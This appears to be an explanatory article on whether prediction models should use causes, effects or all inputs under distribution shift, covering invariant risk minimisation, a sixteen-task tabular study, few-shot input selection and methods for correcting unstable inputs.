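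*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) explains that the original guarantee for invariant risk minimisation holds only for linear models, under certain conditions on the data and environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) identified major failures of the method, and other researchers responded with several variants.

The method can also reject a reliable symptom. As with the word "superb" in reviews, what a symptom implies about the target depends on how common the target is. If a disease is more common in one hospital than another, the best predictor based on the symptom differs between them, so the method penalises using the symptom even though the disease produces it in the same way in both.

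According to *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026), the distribution of an input given the target should stay the same across environments if the input is an effect of the target, while the distribution of the target given the input should stay the same if the input is a cause. A method that enforces the wrong condition discards useful information. Behnam and Wang's method tries three such conditions and gives the most weight to the one that useful features can satisfy.

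### Sixteen tests on real populations

Nastl and Hardt tested whether models that use only causes as inputs do better in new places. They used 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task, they trained models on some groups of people, then tested them on new people from those groups and on a group left out of training. For example, they trained the income models on data from most of the United States and left out New England.

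The researchers sorted the inputs using published research, information from government institutions and advice from a medical practitioner:

- An input was causal if it almost certainly affected the target and the reverse was hard to argue.
- It was arguably causal if it met that standard, if causation might run both ways, or if an effect on the target was plausible but uncertain.
- It was anti-causal if the target almost certainly affected it and the reverse was hard to argue.

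In the diabetes task, education and former smoking were causal. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change how they eat. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. Having health insurance was also anti-causal, since the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

Only five of the 16 tasks had any clearly anti-causal inputs, with 20 such inputs in total:

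| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |

In all 16 tasks, models that used every input had the highest accuracy, within statistical error, on familiar groups and on the new group. They also generally lost less accuracy than the causal models when moved to the new group, and the difference was significant in seven tasks. The causal models lost less in only one task, hospital mortality, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

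In all five tasks that had anti-causal inputs, adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy on the new group. But models that used only the anti-causal inputs did no better than always guessing the more common outcome, and in two tasks they did extremely badly on the new group. One of the inputs for predicting unemployment was whether the person had worked in the past week, which is almost the same as the outcome itself.

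The methods for finding stable inputs did not help. Invariant causal prediction identified at least one cause in only one of the six tasks where the researchers applied it. Eight tasks had enough data for invariant risk minimisation and four related methods, and in those tasks the methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of inputs in each of 14 tasks. Some random sets did better than the full set of inputs in only one task, which was to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly. Those sets all left out the skill that the question tested, although that skill is clearly a cause of the result.

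### Why the causal models lost

One reason is that the strict causal sets were probably incomplete. The researchers left out any doubtful input, so they may have excluded real causes, which the theory requires. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracies for a selection of the same datasets. With XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, accuracy on new groups was 69.9% with the causal inputs, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. Most of the improvement thus came from inputs that may well be causes. A simple neural network did slightly worse with all the inputs (73.3%) than with the arguably causal ones (73.8%), although these models had not been tuned.

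The differences between the groups also arose naturally. People in New England differ from other Americans in many modest ways, but nobody had set their working hours or falsified their insurance records. The study therefore did not test the large interventions on inputs that justify causes-only models in theory. Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory, and question only how often its assumptions hold. In their simulations, causal inputs did best on new data only after a strong shift. They argue that supporters of causal methods now need to find real datasets on which these methods succeed.

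One promising candidate is an earlier study that trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Accuracy dropped sharply in 2008, when the hospital changed its record system, because the new system recorded measurements differently. This resembles replacing the thermometer while the room stays the same. Accuracy held up much better when the researchers first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity.

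Reddy and colleagues propose another explanation, that hidden common causes differ between groups. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the policies differ between states, the relationship between income and food stamps differs too, even though income is a cause. An input that reveals something about the policies can then improve predictions even if it doesn't affect the target. Adding such inputs reduced the error in their simulations.

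Their evidence that this happens in the real datasets is weaker. They estimated how much the relationship between the inputs and the target changed across groups by measuring how much information the group adds about the target once the inputs are known. In seven of eight datasets, the estimates were between 1.88 and 2.13. These figures cannot be right, because a yes-or-no target contains at most one bit of information.

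Some results favour causal methods. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new inputs. Under artificial shifts, its performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. It also kept 91% to 95% of its performance on census data from other states or a later year. But the artificial shifts were designed to leave the causal mechanisms intact, which suits a causal method. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of leaving out backward inputs.

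### A few labelled cases from the new setting

So far, the developer has had to choose the inputs before seeing any correct answers from the new setting. Kostin and colleagues ask how much a few labelled cases help. In their disease example, two causes add up to the target, with some noise, and each of two symptoms equals the target plus noise. All the noise has variance 1. In the new population, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, while the other symptom's mechanism stays the same. Without retraining, the mean squared errors are:

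| Inputs | Error in the new population |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| Everything | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The model with every input is the best of the three until t reaches about 1.2. Above that, the model that drops the shifted symptom and keeps the stable one is best. The model with only the causes is never the best here, but it beats the model with every input once t exceeds about 2.4.

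If the developer does not know which symptom will shift, a few labelled new cases can help to choose the inputs. The procedure trains one model for each plausible set of inputs on the plentiful old data and discards those that look clearly worse than a model trained only on the new cases. It then combines the remaining models, rejects any whose predictions are too far from the combination's, and repeats these two steps until it rejects none.

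The number of labelled cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the good and bad models. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably do better. Large shifts make the bad models much worse, which makes them easier to reject, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large. When the difference is too small to detect, choosing a bad model adds little error.

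In simulations of this example, the procedure chose well for small and large shifts with as few as four labelled cases. For medium shifts, four cases were too few to reject all the bad models, and the procedure did worse than the model that uses the causes and the stable symptom. Its error was much smaller with eight cases. These results are for linear models, and more complicated models may need more data.

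### Correcting an input instead of dropping it

An input may still be informative after its link to the target changes. Suppose the thermometer's noise variance rises to 4, and we have new weather data and thermometer readings but no true room temperatures. We can still work out how to use the thermometer, because the weather affects its reading only by changing the room's temperature.

The covariance between the weather and the reading is still 1, as in training, so the reading still rises one for one with the room temperature. The reading's variance has risen from 2.25 to 6. If the weather and its effect on the room have not changed, the room accounts for 2 of this and the noise for the other 4. The best weights are now 0.8 on the weather and 0.2 on the thermometer. They give an error of 0.8, compared with 2.6 for the old weights and 1.0 for the weather alone.

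*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) presents a general method of this kind for classification:

1. Train a model on inputs whose link to the target is stable.
2. Use it to guess the labels of unlabelled cases in the new setting.
3. Learn from these guesses how the unstable inputs now relate to the target, and correct for the errors in the guesses.
4. Combine the predictions from the stable and unstable inputs.

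The stable and unstable inputs must be independent among cases with the same target value, as the weather and the thermometer are. Given enough unlabelled cases, the stable model then need only be slightly better than chance. But Reddy and colleagues point out that ordinary training remained competitive on a real medical dataset not designed for the method.

A stable effect can correct for a change in the target's own mechanism, which a causes-only model cannot handle. Suppose a blood marker averages 8 in smokers with a disease and 3 in smokers without it. In a new hospital, the marker averages 4 among all smokers. The share of smokers there with the disease must then be (4 − 3) / (8 − 3), or 20%, whatever it was in the training data. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) develops this idea into a method that estimates the chance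 of each label without labelled cases from the new setting. The effect must depend on the target and the other chosen inputs in the same way in every setting, and its average must differ between the labels. The method consistently beat the alternatives tested, in simulations and on data from a physical system of lights and sensors.

Sometimes developers have no data from the new setting but know which mechanism will vary. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) describes a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data do not include, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, at rates that differ between hospitals.

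Dropping aspirin does not solve the problem, because the link between cancer and pain then depends on how many smokers take it. Dropping both inputs leaves only the overall cancer rate. Instead, the researchers treat aspirin as if someone had set it from outside and compute

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

The model no longer treats aspirin as a sign of smoking, but still uses it to interpret the pain. Suppose 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 10% of the others have chest pain; with aspirin, the figures are 50% and 5%. A patient without pain then has a 2.4% chance of cancer if they do not take aspirin and a 5.5% chance if they do, because aspirin may be hiding the pain. These results do not depend on a hospital's prescribing policy. But the method needs a correct causal graph, and for some graphs the training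 data do not determine the required probability.

With images, developers can try to remove only the unstable part of an effect. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) gives the example of diagnosing a disease from X-rays taken at different hospitals. Its method is designed to find features that, among patients with the same diagnosis, have the same distribution in every hospital. It keeps the signs of disease and discards traces of each hospital's procedures. On Camelyon17, a real medical dataset, it was 84.4% accurate, compared with 65.5% for the best rival method they tested.

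### Keep, correct or drop?

Even a stable backward input is unsuitable if it is a leak, if the aim is to change the target, or if another system will try to raise the model's output and could change the input directly.

Otherwise, a developer should usually keep a backward input if the process that produces it is likely to stay the same, or to change too little to cancel the benefit of using it. Bodily symptoms often meet this condition. Prescriptions and insurance records are riskier, because a new policy can suddenly change how they are produced.

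Correcting the input makes sense if the mechanism that produces it will change and the developer can find out how. To do so, the developer needs some labelled cases from the new setting, unlabelled cases together with a relationship that has stayed stable, or a causal graph that shows which mechanism varies.

Dropping the input is safer if it could change greatly without warning, data from the new setting would arrive too late, and a few very large errors would be worse than many moderate ones. The remaining inputs must also predict the target well enough to be useful.

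A developer who keeps the thermometer as an input can watch for changes by comparing its readings with the weather. The difference between the two normally has a mean of zero and a variance of 1.25. But a new heater and a faulty thermometer can shift this difference by the same amount, and the developer can tell them apart only by measuring the room independently.
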